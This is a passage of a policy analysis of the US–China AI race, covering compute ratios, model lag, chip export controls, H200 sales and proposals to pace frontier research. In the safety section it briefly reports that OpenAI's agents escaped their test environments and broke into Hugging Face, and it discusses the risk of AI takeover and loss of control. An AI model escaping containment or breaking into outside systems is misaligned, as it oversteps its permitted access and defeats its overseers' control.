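If each side relies on its own research, even the lower results imply a larger lag than the one observed. A laboratory that progresses 1.9 times as fast as its rival pulls ahead by nearly six months every year. Yet the lag averaged seven months from 2023 to 2025, according to Epoch AI, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was six months behind in October 2026. Either compute speeds up research less than Parrack estimates, or Chinese developers get a large part of their progress from American work. The second explanation is more likely, given how well DeepSeek has kept up while using a fiftieth of the compute.

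Talent could offset some of the difference in compute, though the AI Futures Project thinks it would offset very little. In its model, multiplying the number of top researchers by 1,000 without adding compute speeds up progress only 25-fold, so China's possible two- to fourfold advantage in talent "barely even registers". But if the same power law held for small increases, four times the talent would make research 1.9 times as fast, the same speedup Parrack gets from 3.5 times the compute. The stronger objection to the talent explanation is that China may have no such advantage, because American laboratories recruit from the whole world and pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, after adjusting for the cost of living.

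The exponent may also rise as AI takes over research, because chips would then run AI researchers as well as experiments. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times). METR also found that most of the acceleration probably came from AI doing research. If this continues, the lead in models could grow even if the compute ratio stayed constant.

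### Heim's argument that compute matters most for running AI

In the May 2025 RAND commentary, Heim argued that the gap between the best models was the wrong thing to watch. He compared AI systems to remote employees, and said the number a country can employ depends on its compute. With roughly ten times as much compute, the United States could put ten times as many to work on drug discovery, logistics or AI research, even if Chinese models were just as good. But his chart gave the United States 77% of the world's compute and China 12%, which is closer to six to one.

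Heim also forecast that Chinese models would probably match American ones in 2025, but they didn't on the ECI. Although DeepSeek-R1 came within about three points in January, the gap had widened to about nine by November, and every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. The mistake doesn't weaken his main argument, which he designed to hold even if the models were equal.

In *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?* (2026), Parrack credits the argument to Heim and extends it using a compute ratio of nine to one. If China spent half its compute on research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have 8.5 units left for running AI and China would have 0.5, a ratio of 17 to one. This assumes a single American research effort. If three competing American laboratories each spent as much compute on research as China, the ratio would be 15 to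 one. The nine-to-one ratio may also be too high for this purpose, because running models often depends on memory bandwidth, in which the five largest American developers lead by about six to one.

### The case that efficiency erodes the lead

The number of AI workers also depends on how much compute each one needs, and Chinese developers have worked hard to reduce that amount. Brendan Burke, an analyst at the research firm Futurum, told Fortune that Chinese laboratories had cut the compute needed for attention (the step in which a model compares pieces of text with one another) by a factor of ten. He said the shortage of chips had forced them to look for better methods, while American laboratories used more compute (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*). Attention is only part of a model's computation, so the total saving is less than tenfold except on very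 long texts.

Ameya Kanitkar, co-founder of the measurement firm Larridin, says Chinese models handle about 75% of engineering tasks reasonably well at a fifth of the cost in the companies it tracks. If the lower price came entirely from using less compute, a country with a ninth of the chips could do five ninths as much of this work. But some of the price difference must come from profit margins and smaller models, and American companies can also run smaller models for easy tasks.

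An efficient method helps China catch up only until American labs adopt it, and Chinese labs publish most of their methods. To keep reducing the American lead, Chinese labs would have to find new methods faster than American labs could copy them. Epoch AI sees little reason to expect this, since OpenAI and Google developed many of the most important innovations, including scaling laws and reasoning models.

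The argument is stronger for tasks of fixed difficulty. If the compute needed for a given ability falls fourfold a year, an eightfold shortage of compute delays China by a year and a half, even if it adds no chips. Once a cheap model reads a factory's invoices correctly, the factory gains nothing from a better one. In drug discovery or AI research, however, more ability stays useful.

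## Do the figures show that US chip controls are working?

A large American lead doesn't prove that US chip controls work, and a small one wouldn't prove that they have failed. American companies already designed the best AI chips and spent more on them before October 2022, so the United States would probably lead in compute even if Washington had restricted nothing. To find out how much the controls have added, an analyst has to compare the actual lead with the one that would have existed without them:

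effect of the controls = actual compute ratio ÷ ratio without controls

Judging whether the controls are working requires comparing the actual US–China ratio with what it would have been without them. The actual ratio can be measured, with some uncertainty, but the other can only be guessed. Most public claims about the controls leave out this comparison and rely on a single measure of the lead, so their conclusions depend on which measure they use.

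| Measure | US lead in late 2026, unless stated | Apparent verdict on the controls | Who cites it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock by location of the chips | About 11 to 1 | Working | Supporters |
| Compute by home country of the user | 8.1 to 1 | Working, but leaking | Supporters who want to restrict rental |
| Training compute of leading models | From 4 to 1 to over 100 to 1 (2025 models) | Working, or beside the point | Supporters stress the gap; sceptics stress how well Chinese models do despite it |
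| Lag of the best models | 3–9 months | Unclear | Both sides |
| Arena score | 2.7% (Stanford's 2026 report) | Failing | Sceptics |
| Share of use on OpenRouter | None: Chinese models have over half the tokens | Backfiring | Sceptics and Chinese media |

Some of these measures are much closer than others to what the controls restrict. A ban on selling chips should first affect how many chips China has, then the models its companies train. It should have only a slight effect on which models' answers people prefer. Share of use is the worst test because Chinese models can run on American chips, so their share could rise even if the controls worked perfectly.

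### How much of the gap comes from spending

In 2025 the AI Futures Project published two estimates that make a rough calculation possible. Chinese companies were spending about a quarter as much as American companies on AI chips, and the controls made compute about 60% more expensive for them. Together these give the ratio of new compute:

spending ratio × price ratio = 4 × 1.6 = 6.4

If Washington had lifted the controls and Chinese companies had kept spending the same amount, the ratio would have fallen to 4. The controls therefore directly account for a factor of only 1.6, and the difference in spending accounts for the remaining factor of 4. The stock of AI compute triples every year, so a ratio of 6.4 equals about 20 months of growth, and the controls account for five of them.

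This result depends on the assumption that Chinese spending would have been the same without controls. Companies may spend less because they can't buy the chips they want. Controls could also raise spending, for example by prompting the state to subsidise domestic chips. The table keeps the actual ratio at 6.4 and varies only this assumption.

| Effect of the controls on Chinese spending | Ratio without controls | Factor due to the controls | Months of compute growth |
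|---|---|---|---|
| Raised it by a quarter | 5.0 | 1.3 | 3 |
| None | 4.0 | 1.6 | 5 |
| Cut it by a third | 2.7 | 2.4 | 10 |
| Cut it by half | 2.0 | 3.2 | 13 |

The argument for the lower rows comes from the Council on Foreign Relations, which found in December 2025 that American cloud companies were investing seven times as much in AI data centres as their Chinese competitors. It also cited a Goldman Sachs projection that the ratio would reach nine by 2027. Its main explanation is that Chinese companies can't get enough chips to fill more data centres. If the spending gap is sevenfold and the price penalty is the same, the US adds 11.2 times as much new compute, but the controls directly account for only a factor of 1.6. How much of the rest they explain depends on why Chinese companies spend so little.

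Recent orders suggest that money isn't the only constraint on Chinese developers. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, a weaker Nvidia graphics card that complies with the export rules, at a combined list price of over $35 billion. Companies that were only short of money would be unlikely to order so much weaker hardware. But the orders could be cancelled, and Brookings lists limited capital as a separate constraint.

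Before the controls, China supplied 20–25% of Nvidia's revenue, according to the Council, which gives a rough idea of what Chinese spending might have been without them. CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) puts the American share of AI compute outside China at about 85%. If American buyers accounted for the same share of Nvidia's sales outside China before the controls, they were spending 2.6 to 3.4 times as much as Chinese buyers. Dividing 6.4 by those ratios gives a factor of 1.9 to 2.5 as the effect of the controls. That may be too high, because much of Nvidia's revenue in those years came from graphics cards for games, and American spending might have grown faster than Chinese spending after 2022 even without the controls.

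These factors can also be converted into a lag between models. If both countries share algorithms that improve fourfold a year, a factor of 1.6 to 2.5 in compute equals a lead of about two to four months. Chinese models trail by three to nine months, so the controls could plausibly account for around half of the lag. This is only a rough guide, because it assumes that the ratio of new compute between the countries also holds between their leading laboratories.

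### How long a rule takes to have an effect

A new rule changes a country's stock of chips slowly, because companies keep the chips they already have. Suppose China's stock would otherwise triple every year, and a rule halves the number of chips its companies buy each year. After one year they have two thirds of the chips they would have had without the rule, after two years 56%, and only after several years close to half.

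Export controls take even longer to show up in models. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China only until November 2023, and released the model 13 months later. The AI Futures Project attributes much of DeepSeek's success to chips it bought just before the restrictions took hold. DeepSeek-R1, which came close to the American frontier in January 2025, is therefore mainly evidence about the October 2022 rule, which Nvidia designed the H800 to get around.

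The gap on the ECI then grew from about three points to nine by November 2025. The stricter 2023 rule could have caused this after a delay, but so could a strong year for American reasoning models, and the scores don't show which did.

The newest rule can't have affected any figure for 2026. It took effect on 19 November, and data centres that already provide significant compute to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, according to Morrison Foerster.

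Enforcement can also lag behind the rules. AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips went to data centres used by Chinese AI companies during the 18 months when Washington kept the AI Diffusion Rule on the books but didn't enforce it. Compute figures from those months therefore partly reflect the lack of enforcement.

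### Evidence that the controls work

The Council on Foreign Relations compared Huawei's output with Nvidia's and concluded that Huawei was falling further behind. To avoid understating China's capacity, it assumed that Huawei would make twice as many chips in 2025 as the highest public estimate, and five times that number by 2027. The table's shares by number of chips are based on these assumptions.

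| Year | Huawei chips | Nvidia chips | Huawei's output as a share of Nvidia's, by number | By computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 0.8 million | 4.5 million | 18% | 5% |
| 2026 | 2 million | 6.75 million | 30% | 4% |
| 2027 | 4 million | 10.1 million | 40% | 2% |

Huawei catches up quickly in the number of chips but falls further behind in computing power, because Nvidia's chips improve much faster. Under the two companies' published plans, Nvidia's best chip would go from about five times as powerful as Huawei's in late 2025 to 17 times in the second half of 2027. On a lower estimate of Huawei's output, the share for 2027 falls to 1%. The Council attributes the widening gap to export controls on chipmaking equipment, which have kept SMIC at the 7-nanometre level of manufacturing. Nvidia last used that level for the A100, released in 2020.

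Peak processing rates may even overstate how well Huawei's chips perform. The Council reports that DeepSeek's researchers found the Ascend 910C performed 60% as well as an H100. Its advertised 8-bit rate is 77% of the H100's, so totals based on advertised rates would overstate the compute that China gets from this chip by more than a quarter.

The comparison is good evidence that China can't yet replace the chips it is denied. It is weaker evidence about China's total compute, since Chinese-made chips supply only about a third of what Chinese companies use, by ChinaTalk's count. It also doesn't isolate the effect of the controls that began in October 2022, because Washington had already stopped TSMC from making Huawei's chips in 2020, and SMIC was behind TSMC even before that.

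Chinese companies complain about the shortage. Besides Liang Wenfeng's remark in 2024, DeepSeek named compute as its main constraint in its December 2025 paper on V3.2, according to the Council. Such statements deserve some weight, because a company gains little by advertising a weakness. But American developers are short of chips too, and the Council says Nvidia can barely meet US demand, so these complaints don't show that the controls caused the shortage in China.

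Prices are better evidence, because a shortage specific to China should make chips more expensive there. AsiaOne reports that by the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. That is roughly $115,000 per chip, including its share of the rest of the server.

A licensed H200 costs far less. *Regulations and implications of selling Nvidia's H200 chips* cites an estimate that the US government's 25% fee would raise $6.5 billion, which implies sales of $26 billion, or about $29,000 per chip for 890,000 chips. Even allowing for the rest of the server, unofficial buyers seem to pay a much larger premium than the AI Futures Project's 60%, though that figure is an average over all Chinese compute. Beijing has added to the premium by holding back H200s that Washington had licensed.

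Reports of a widening lag in late 2026 are weaker evidence that the controls are working than they appear. Raschka's estimate of the lag for open-weight models grew by 29 days between 4 November and 3 December only because no better open model came out in that time. If the controls were steadily holding Chinese developers back, each major release should arrive further behind the frontier than the last, but by Raschka's count K3.1 Pro arrived closer to it than Kimi K3 had.

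The other widely reported sign is K3.1 Pro's drop on the Artificial Analysis index after the change to harder tests. The drop doesn't show when the gap opened or whether a lack of chips caused it.

### Evidence that the controls fail or backfire

Arena is the least informative of the rankings for judging whether chip controls work. Sceptics can cite the 2.7% gap that Stanford reports there as near-parity, but a small lead in votes is compatible with a large lead in harder work. Arena also doesn't measure how many people or AI agents a country can serve, which depends directly on its chips.

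Offshore rental is a stronger objection, because it concerns compute itself. Counting chips by user instead of location cuts the American lead by about a quarter, from 11:1 to 8.1:1. BIS (2026) presents its November rule as a way to stop companies from using foreign data centres to get around existing restrictions. The count by user is clearly the right one for judging that rule.

The same two ratios give a rough upper limit on the new rule's effect. If the rule ended all Chinese rental of foreign chips and nothing replaced them, the ratio by user would rise to about 11, an increase equal to roughly three months of growth in compute. The real effect will probably be smaller, because Chinese firms can still rent amounts below the threshold and, according to AsiaOne, the licence requirement doesn't apply to systems used by online retailers and social media companies.

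The ban can still have a large effect even though some chips are smuggled into China. Smuggled chips make up perhaps a sixth of the compute available to Chinese firms. In October, sellers in mainland China were offering servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which remain under US controls, for more than 20 million yuan each, AsiaOne reports. At such prices, the ban works like a heavy tax, because a company gets far fewer chips for its money.

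Some argue that the controls backfired by giving Huawei and other Chinese designers a protected market. Chip output is a better test of this than market share. Chinese suppliers had 41% of the country's AI server market in 2025, by IDC's estimate, but their share rises whenever Nvidia has to leave, even if Chinese factories make no extra chips. CNAS expected China to make the equivalent of 390,000 H200s in 2026, an average of two other estimates. The Institute for Progress calculated in March that a million exported chips would be about four times China's own output, which implies roughly 250,000.

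Chinese companies might have bought far more than that from Nvidia. A fifth of Nvidia's 2025 output, in line with China's old share of its revenue, would have been 900,000 chips. Most of Nvidia's production was Blackwell by then, so those chips would have amounted to close to 2 million H100-equivalents. Domestic production replaces only a fraction of that amount, and some of it would have existed without the controls, because Beijing wanted its own chip industry anyway.

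Some of the chips counted as Chinese weren't made in China. According to CNAS, researchers discovered in late 2024 that Huawei had probably used a front company, Sophgo, to obtain nearly 3 million processors from TSMC. The Ascend 910Bs and 910Cs in ChinaTalk's count need only about 1.9 million processors, including two for each 910C, so TSMC could have made all of them. The Council on Foreign Relations also raises this possibility. This was a serious failure of enforcement, but it also undermines the claim that the controls have already produced a strong Chinese chip industry.

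The controls could more plausibly backfire over a longer period. The AI Futures Project expected China to make significant numbers of its own advanced chips in the early 2030s if enforcement stayed mediocre, and in the late 2030s if the US enforced the controls strictly and extended them to more equipment. It thought strict enforcement could preserve a strong American lead until 2035 or later, while lax enforcement would let the lead shrink to almost nothing by 2030. Someone who expects the most important advances before 2030 has little reason to worry about Huawei's factories in 2035, but if progress is slower, a Chinese industry that no longer needs American suppliers is a greater concern.

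### H200 sales as a test case

The H200 is an unusual case where forecasts can be compared with events, because Washington loosened the control on a single chip and analysts estimated in advance how many China would get. CNAS started from about 2 million H200s sold worldwide, assumed that American buyers had taken 85% of them, and halved the result to apply the cap in the January rule. That gave 850,000 H200s, and adding a comparable AMD chip brought the total to about 890,000 H200-equivalents. If officials approved every eligible type of chip, the total would be 2.3 million. Before the cap existed, the Council on Foreign Relations had analyzed a scenario of 3 million H200s in 2026.

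Actual shipments were a small fraction of this. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reported in August that ByteDance and Tencent had received about 10,000 each. By November, several large internet companies had obtained similar numbers. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to AsiaOne. At $29,000 each, that would be about 82,000 chips. Those sales were only 2.2% of the $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue that Nvidia reported for the quarter.

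About 600,000 more H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in early November, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters. That number is hard to reconcile with the $2.4 billion in Nvidia's accounts, which would pay for that many chips only at $4,000 each. Nvidia may not have recorded them as sales to China yet, or the number may be wrong. Either way, most of them probably aren't in use. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* says most of the licensed chips must stay in Hong Kong, which can't power them.

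The next table shows how each quantity would change the ratio of American to Chinese compute, with each H200 counted as one H100-equivalent. The 2025 column uses 16 million H100-equivalents for the American cloud companies and 1.8 million for Chinese firms at home. The 2026 column uses an American stock of 48 million, on the assumption that it tripled, and a Chinese stock of 4.3 million without H200s, chosen so that the ratio roughly matches Pilz and Khan's 11 to one.

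| H200s added to China's stock | Basis | Ratio with end-2025 stocks | Ratio with end-2026 stocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 8.9 | 11.2 |
| 82,000 | Nvidia's reported sales | 8.5 | 11.0 |
| 200,000 | Upper limit of Beijing's reported approvals | 8.0 | 10.7 |
| 890,000 | The January cap | 5.9 | 9.2 |
| 2.3 million | Every eligible type of chip | 3.9 | 7.3 |
| 3 million | The Council's scenario | 3.3 | 6.6 |

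With end-2026 stocks, the chips Nvidia reported selling lower the ratio by about 2%, equal to six days of growth in compute. Sales up to the cap would have lowered it by a sixth, or two months of growth, and the Council's 3 million chips would have lowered it by two fifths, or nearly six months. These effects are smaller than with 2025 stocks because the same number of H200s is added to a larger Chinese stock. CNAS expected the American lead to widen even with the exports, as long as their volume stayed fixed and American compute kept growing about threefold a year.

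The table assumes that making H200s for China doesn't reduce the supply of chips to American buyers. CNAS doubts this, because the H200 uses the same TSMC production lines as Blackwell, and the leading supplier of the H200's memory had sold out for the year.

Some forecasts made the exports look larger by comparing them with a year's production instead of the whole stock. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), calculated that sales up to the cap would raise China's processing power by over 250% from its projected 2026 baseline. That implies a baseline below 360,000 H200s, which is close to estimates of one year's domestic output. The same sales would increase the 1.8 million H100-equivalents that Chinese firms already had in China by about 50%. The Council's "two-to-three-year boost" also compares the exports with what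 China could make each year.

A national ratio can also hide a large change at one laboratory. DeepSeek has the equivalent of about 88,000 H100s, based on Pilz and Khan's estimate. James reports that the US licences are thought to allow up to 100,000 H200s per company. If DeepSeek received all 100,000, its compute would more than double, but the national figures would barely change. IAPS calculated that 280,000 H200s would have put DeepSeek level with xAI's Colossus 2, one of the largest American data centres, as it stood in March 2026.

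China has few H200s because Beijing kept most of them out, so the small number is not a success for US controls. Washington had licensed far more than arrived. Chinese officials told companies in July that they could buy limited quantities for training, and wanted them to favor Chinese processors for inference, according to a report in The Information cited by AsiaOne. The Council on Foreign Relations had argued in 2025 that China's refusal of the weaker H20 was almost certainly a negotiating tactic. That explanation is less convincing now that Beijing has also restricted the much better H200, although it may be holding out for Blackwell. CNAS suggested that Beijing also wants to keep the supply of Nvidia chips uncertain so that Huawei's customers stay with Huawei. This motive fits the instructions on inference better.

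If Beijing would have blocked large imports anyway, a complete US ban on the H200 would have made almost no difference in 2026. The ban on Blackwell could matter more, since Chinese buyers pay over three times as much for a Blackwell server as for an H200 server. The order for 3 million RTX Pro 5500s could also matter more. At list price, the order is worth nearly 15 times Nvidia's reported sales of licensed H200s, and Washington already allows the card. If Beijing lets the cards in, China's stock of AI compute could rise considerably without any change in US rules, as it did when Chinese companies bought 1.5 million H20s.

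## How large a lead would be enough?

Whether the US lead is large enough depends on what it is for. People who want the US to lead give four main reasons, and a different measure is relevant to each.

| Purpose | Measure | What would be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Having a dangerous capability first | Forward-looking lag in that capability | Longer than defenders need to prepare |
| Time to make AI systems safe | Months of lead that the US can give up | Longer than the safety work takes |
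| Economic and military weight | Compute available for inference | More AI workers than China where it matters |
| Influence over what the world uses | Deployment scale | Enough users that other countries build on American AI |

### The leads that officials and companies have asked for

The best-known American target is as large a lead as possible. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, delivered a few weeks before the October 2022 chip controls, Sullivan (2022) called for this in foundational technologies such as advanced chips. He rejected the "sliding scale", an older policy of staying only a couple of generations ahead in key technologies. CSIS's *Schrödinger’s Cat Emerges from the Bag* called his remarks on protecting technology the administration's most explicit statement yet of its new policy.

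That aim gives officials a reason to tighten any control that widens the gap, but no reason to stop tightening. The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026) describes the "Sullivan doctrine" more modestly, as staying several generations ahead. After leaving office, Sullivan wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that Washington needs "a clear definition of success" in its technological rivalry with China.

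Anthropic's *2028* (2026) calls a lead of 12–24 months in frontier capabilities by 2028 "enormously advantageous" and gives several reasons. China would not match 2028's American models until 2029 or 2030, which would give democracies time to set rules for AI. Companies and governments would feel less pressure to skimp on safety. Better models would attract customers at home and abroad, and the US would have more leverage in talks with Beijing.

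These are reasons to prefer a longer lead, but they don't show that eight months would be too little or that 24 would be enough. In Anthropic's favourable scenario, the lead is still growing in 2028. The range seems to be what the company thinks is achievable, not what it has calculated to be necessary. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* goes further and compares the company's confidence to religious faith. Anthropic would also benefit commercially if its Chinese competitors fell behind.

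In an August 2026 report, the Institute for Progress (IFP) reaches a similar upper figure, with a lead of more than two years in the best case. It estimates that a tenfold compute advantage gives a lead of about eight months. Stricter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment could raise the advantage to well over a hundredfold, which IFP expects would add several months. Stopping distillation might add another seven months, according to a US industry estimate.

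The 23-month total is plausible if each part is. If the lag grows with the logarithm of the compute ratio, raising the ratio from 10 to 100 doubles the lag from eight months to 16, and another seven months bring the total to 23. But to reach a hundredfold ratio, the US would have to close four routes by which China now gets chips: licensed sales, smuggling, foreign factories and cloud rental.

### Having a dangerous capability first

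The US needs only a small lead to keep China from getting a capability first, provided it is sure of that lead. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built a model like Claude Mythos Preview before an American one, Beijing could have used it to break into American infrastructure. Anthropic expects governments to deploy new military capabilities within weeks.

Defenders need a longer lead, because they have to find and repair weaknesses before the other side can exploit them. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to fix more security bugs in Firefox in one month than it had in all of 2025. GLM-5.3, which Anthropic judged similar at building exploits, followed Mythos Preview by little more than four months, so this one well-run browser had a useful head start.

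A lead of several months would be far too short for many other systems. IFP proposes a three-year national effort to shift the advantage in software security to defenders. It expects biology to be harder still, because attacks are cheaper and quicker to prepare than defences, which depend on factories and physical equipment. Several months would not be enough to build these from nothing, so governments would have to start before a dangerous model existed.

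A national forecast can also overstate the warning time. scaling01 expected China to take about 11 months to match Mythos Preview's general ability, but GLM-5.3 came close to matching it in one dangerous skill in less than half that time.

### Months to spend on safety

A lead gives developers time for safety work only if they use up part of it. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to help develop ways to "pace" automated AI research. That summer, OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environments and broken into Hugging Face. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it for alignment (making AI systems reliably do what people intend).

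In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still opposes a pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model can help develop its successors. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project supports the idea but expects it to gain little time, and thinks making the risk very small would take many years.

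The table compares these delays with a seven-month US lead, assuming that China doesn't slow down. The delays in the first three rows are forecasts by members of the AI Futures Project. Two are for full automation of AI research, and one is for the "intelligence explosion", a rapid acceleration as AI improves AI.

| Measure or goal | Delay | What remains of seven months |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period, which Anthropic is trying | About 2 weeks | 6.5 months |
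| 60–90-day waiting period | About 2 months | 5 months |
| 15% cap on compute for capabilities research | About 1 year | Nothing; 5 months short |
| Amodei's extra time for alignment | 1–2 years | Nothing; 5–17 months short |
| Lifland's requirement for very small risk | Many years | Nothing; years short |

Larsen and Dean (2026) propose the cap in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* and illustrate it with a company that now spends 64% of its compute on such research. They think even a year's delay would most likely be too short to prevent AI from taking over, and want governments to use the delay to negotiate something more durable.

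Amodei's one to two years match the lead Anthropic hopes for. If the US gained that lead and spent all of it on safety, it would have little or nothing left for the lead's other purposes. Amodei also wants companies in democracies to coordinate and Washington to seek an agreement with Beijing, so he isn't relying on the lead alone. If Lifland is right about the time required, no proposed lead would be enough without such an agreement. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how hard alignment is, and we can't resolve it by measuring the US–China gap.

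The lead is also measured between countries, but competing companies decide how to use it. A laboratory seven months ahead of China may be only weeks ahead of its nearest American rival. Amodei notes that some forms of coordination among American companies are legally difficult and would need government support.

### Forethought's case that the US can afford to slow down

Parrack, at Forethought, argues that the US has room to pace its frontier research because its real advantage over China is a compute lead of about nine to one. That ratio equals two years of growth in chip stocks, far more than the US lead of a few months in models. Pacing here means running frontier research below its maximum speed while continuing to deploy AI. The essay assumes that pacing has safety benefits and considers only its effect on national security.

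The argument is that American laboratories could match Chinese research with only some of their chips and use the rest for safety and security. The US could also field several AI defenders for every Chinese attacker, and time spent securing laboratories would protect the lead from theft.

Parrack also suggests that pacing might not slow development, since failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. Those delays are a good reason for OpenAI to be careful, but they are weaker evidence that pacing wouldn't slow the United States as a whole, because other American laboratories kept working in the meantime.

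Parrack considers three ways the compute argument could fail.

**China might pool its compute while the US could not.** Parrack answers that the gap is large enough that, if China put half its compute into research, each American laboratory could match it with a small fraction of its own. This holds for the United States as a whole but probably not for one company. If the American stock tripled to 48 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and was about eight times the Chinese stock, Chinese companies would have about 6 million. Half of that is 3 million, or two thirds of what OpenAI or Anthropic has. However, most American chips were outside the five largest developers at the end of 2025, so cloud companies could rent more of them to a laboratory that needed to keep up.

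**Export controls might fail during the slowdown.** The plan depends on the compute gap, so slowing down makes the controls more important. They would have to fail badly to remove the gap quickly. Even 3 million extra H200s, the largest scenario for 2026, would lower the ratio by only two fifths, from 9:1 to more than 5:1. A slowdown of several years would be riskier, since China would have time to build its own chip supply. Parrack's case for using the time to strengthen security applies here too, because chip controls can be tightened at the same time as model security.

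**The US might accidentally let China pull ahead.** To prevent this, Parrack proposes keeping American research compute above China's, for example at twice as much, and giving up only the rest. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, American research would be about 1.4 times as fast as China's, and the US would keep extending its lead even with less compute. But Chinese developers seem to get much of their progress from American work, so twice the compute might not keep the US ahead.

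AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) argues that slowing down also requires Washington to make a serious effort to secure matching restraint from Beijing. Parrack's argument matters most if that effort fails, because it is about how much the US could do alone.

### Influence over what other countries use

Nobody has named a sufficient lead in deployment. Carnegie Endowment (2026) wants to keep AI's centre of gravity in the democratic world, which it thinks requires changing relative progress rather than speeding up AI in general. It therefore recommends that democracies remove obstacles to building data centres, such as slow permits and long waits for grid connections, and pool their strengths across the supply chain. On this view, a data centre in an allied country counts toward the lead, although a US–China ratio leaves it out.

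Better models don't guarantee influence. Anthropic accepts that China could overcome having weaker models by adopting AI faster and selling cheap systems abroad. It compares this to how Huawei succeeded by selling network equipment that was cheap and good enough. If what JPMorganChase calls China's bet on adoption succeeds, adding six months to the American lead in models would do little for American influence, and lower prices might do more.

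### The case against pursuing a larger lead

Abiri (2025), a law professor, argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that leads in AI disappear too quickly to justify weakening safety rules. He rejects what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must drop safety oversight to win the race, and the three assumptions behind it: that the extra speed creates a lasting lead, that regulation seriously slows innovation, and that racing makes a country safer.

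On the first, he points out that the gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. On the second, he argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment, and that environmental standards helped create Tesla and BYD. On the third, he expects deregulation to make cyberattacks and disinformation easier in the near term, spread the means to make biological weapons later, and eventually leave countries with AI they can't control. Each country's attempt to get ahead would make all of them less safe.

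The percentages are weak evidence, for the same reason as Stanford's 2.7%. GLM-5.3's arrival four months after Mythos Preview supports Abiri's argument better. But the average lag was about seven months from 2023 to 2025, as new advantages replaced those that expired. His argument is therefore a strong case against giving up safety to keep one capability from China, but it does less to refute the value of staying several months ahead. It also doesn't apply to chips, which China can't copy by reading a paper.

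Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* reaches a similar policy conclusion from the opposite premise. It starts from a tenfold compute advantage, and its guess is that the safety rules that advocates propose would affect the race by perhaps 1–2%. A 2% loss would reduce the advantage from 10 to 1 to 9.8 to 1. So ordinary safety rules look acceptable whether the lead is fleeting or large. This doesn't apply to a slowdown of many months, which would reduce the lead much more.

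The strongest reply to both is that the race could be decided permanently. Thiessen (2026), in *The AI danger that matters most?*, quotes Chris Brose, president of the defence company Anduril, who warns that a country behind in self-improving AI might never catch up. If so, even a small risk of losing the lead could outweigh a large improvement in safety. But self-improvement is also why Amodei and Lifland fear losing control, so it makes both racing and falling behind more dangerous.

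Theft is a separate problem for anyone who relies on a lead in models. IFP reports that well-resourced state-backed groups can already steal a model's weights and that AI companies can't stop them. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can take it overnight. One response is to improve security. RAND estimates that a highly secure data centre for running models would cost $277–345 million at full scale, which is little compared with what the companies spend. However, the AI Futures Project warns that very strict security would slow research, because many researchers would quit if employers isolated them on a military base. A lead in chips would also limit what China could do with a stolen model. With an eighth of the compute, it could run only about an eighth as many copies.

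The hardest objection to answer may be that the pursuit of a lead has no stopping point. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the US can't just stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities it should lead in, by how much and for how long, and how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* similarly criticizes American policy for not specifying what China would gain by reaching AGI first. If Washington wants as large a lead as possible, no Chinese concession would satisfy it, and Beijing has good reason to build its own chips and copy what it can.

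Anthropic replies that the competition has no finish line, and that talks on AI safety work best when the US is far ahead. Lifland would instead pause research early to show Beijing that Washington is serious, and then negotiate. There is little evidence about which approach would work. If Washington tied its target lead to a purpose, such as having enough time to repair critical software, it would at least be telling Beijing what the controls were for, although Beijing might not believe that Washington would stop there.

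### A six-month slowdown

Suppose the US leads by seven months in models and by eight to one in compute, which is close to most current estimates. If American laboratories stopped improving their frontier models for six months while Chinese developers continued at the same pace, the US would use up six months of its model lead. Running American research at half speed for a year would have the same effect.

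The table also assumes that both countries keep buying chips, that their stocks triple each year, and that each had been using half its compute for research. During the stop, American companies move half their research compute to safety work and the other half to inference.

| Measure | Before | At the end of the stop |
|---|---|---|
| Backward-looking lag | 7 months | 7 months |
| Forward-looking lag | 7 months | 1 month |
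| Gap on the ECI | 8.2 points | 1.2 points |
| Total compute | 8 to 1 | 8 to 1 |
| Compute for inference | 8 to 1 | 12 to 1 |
| Deployment scale | Depends on the count | Little direct change |

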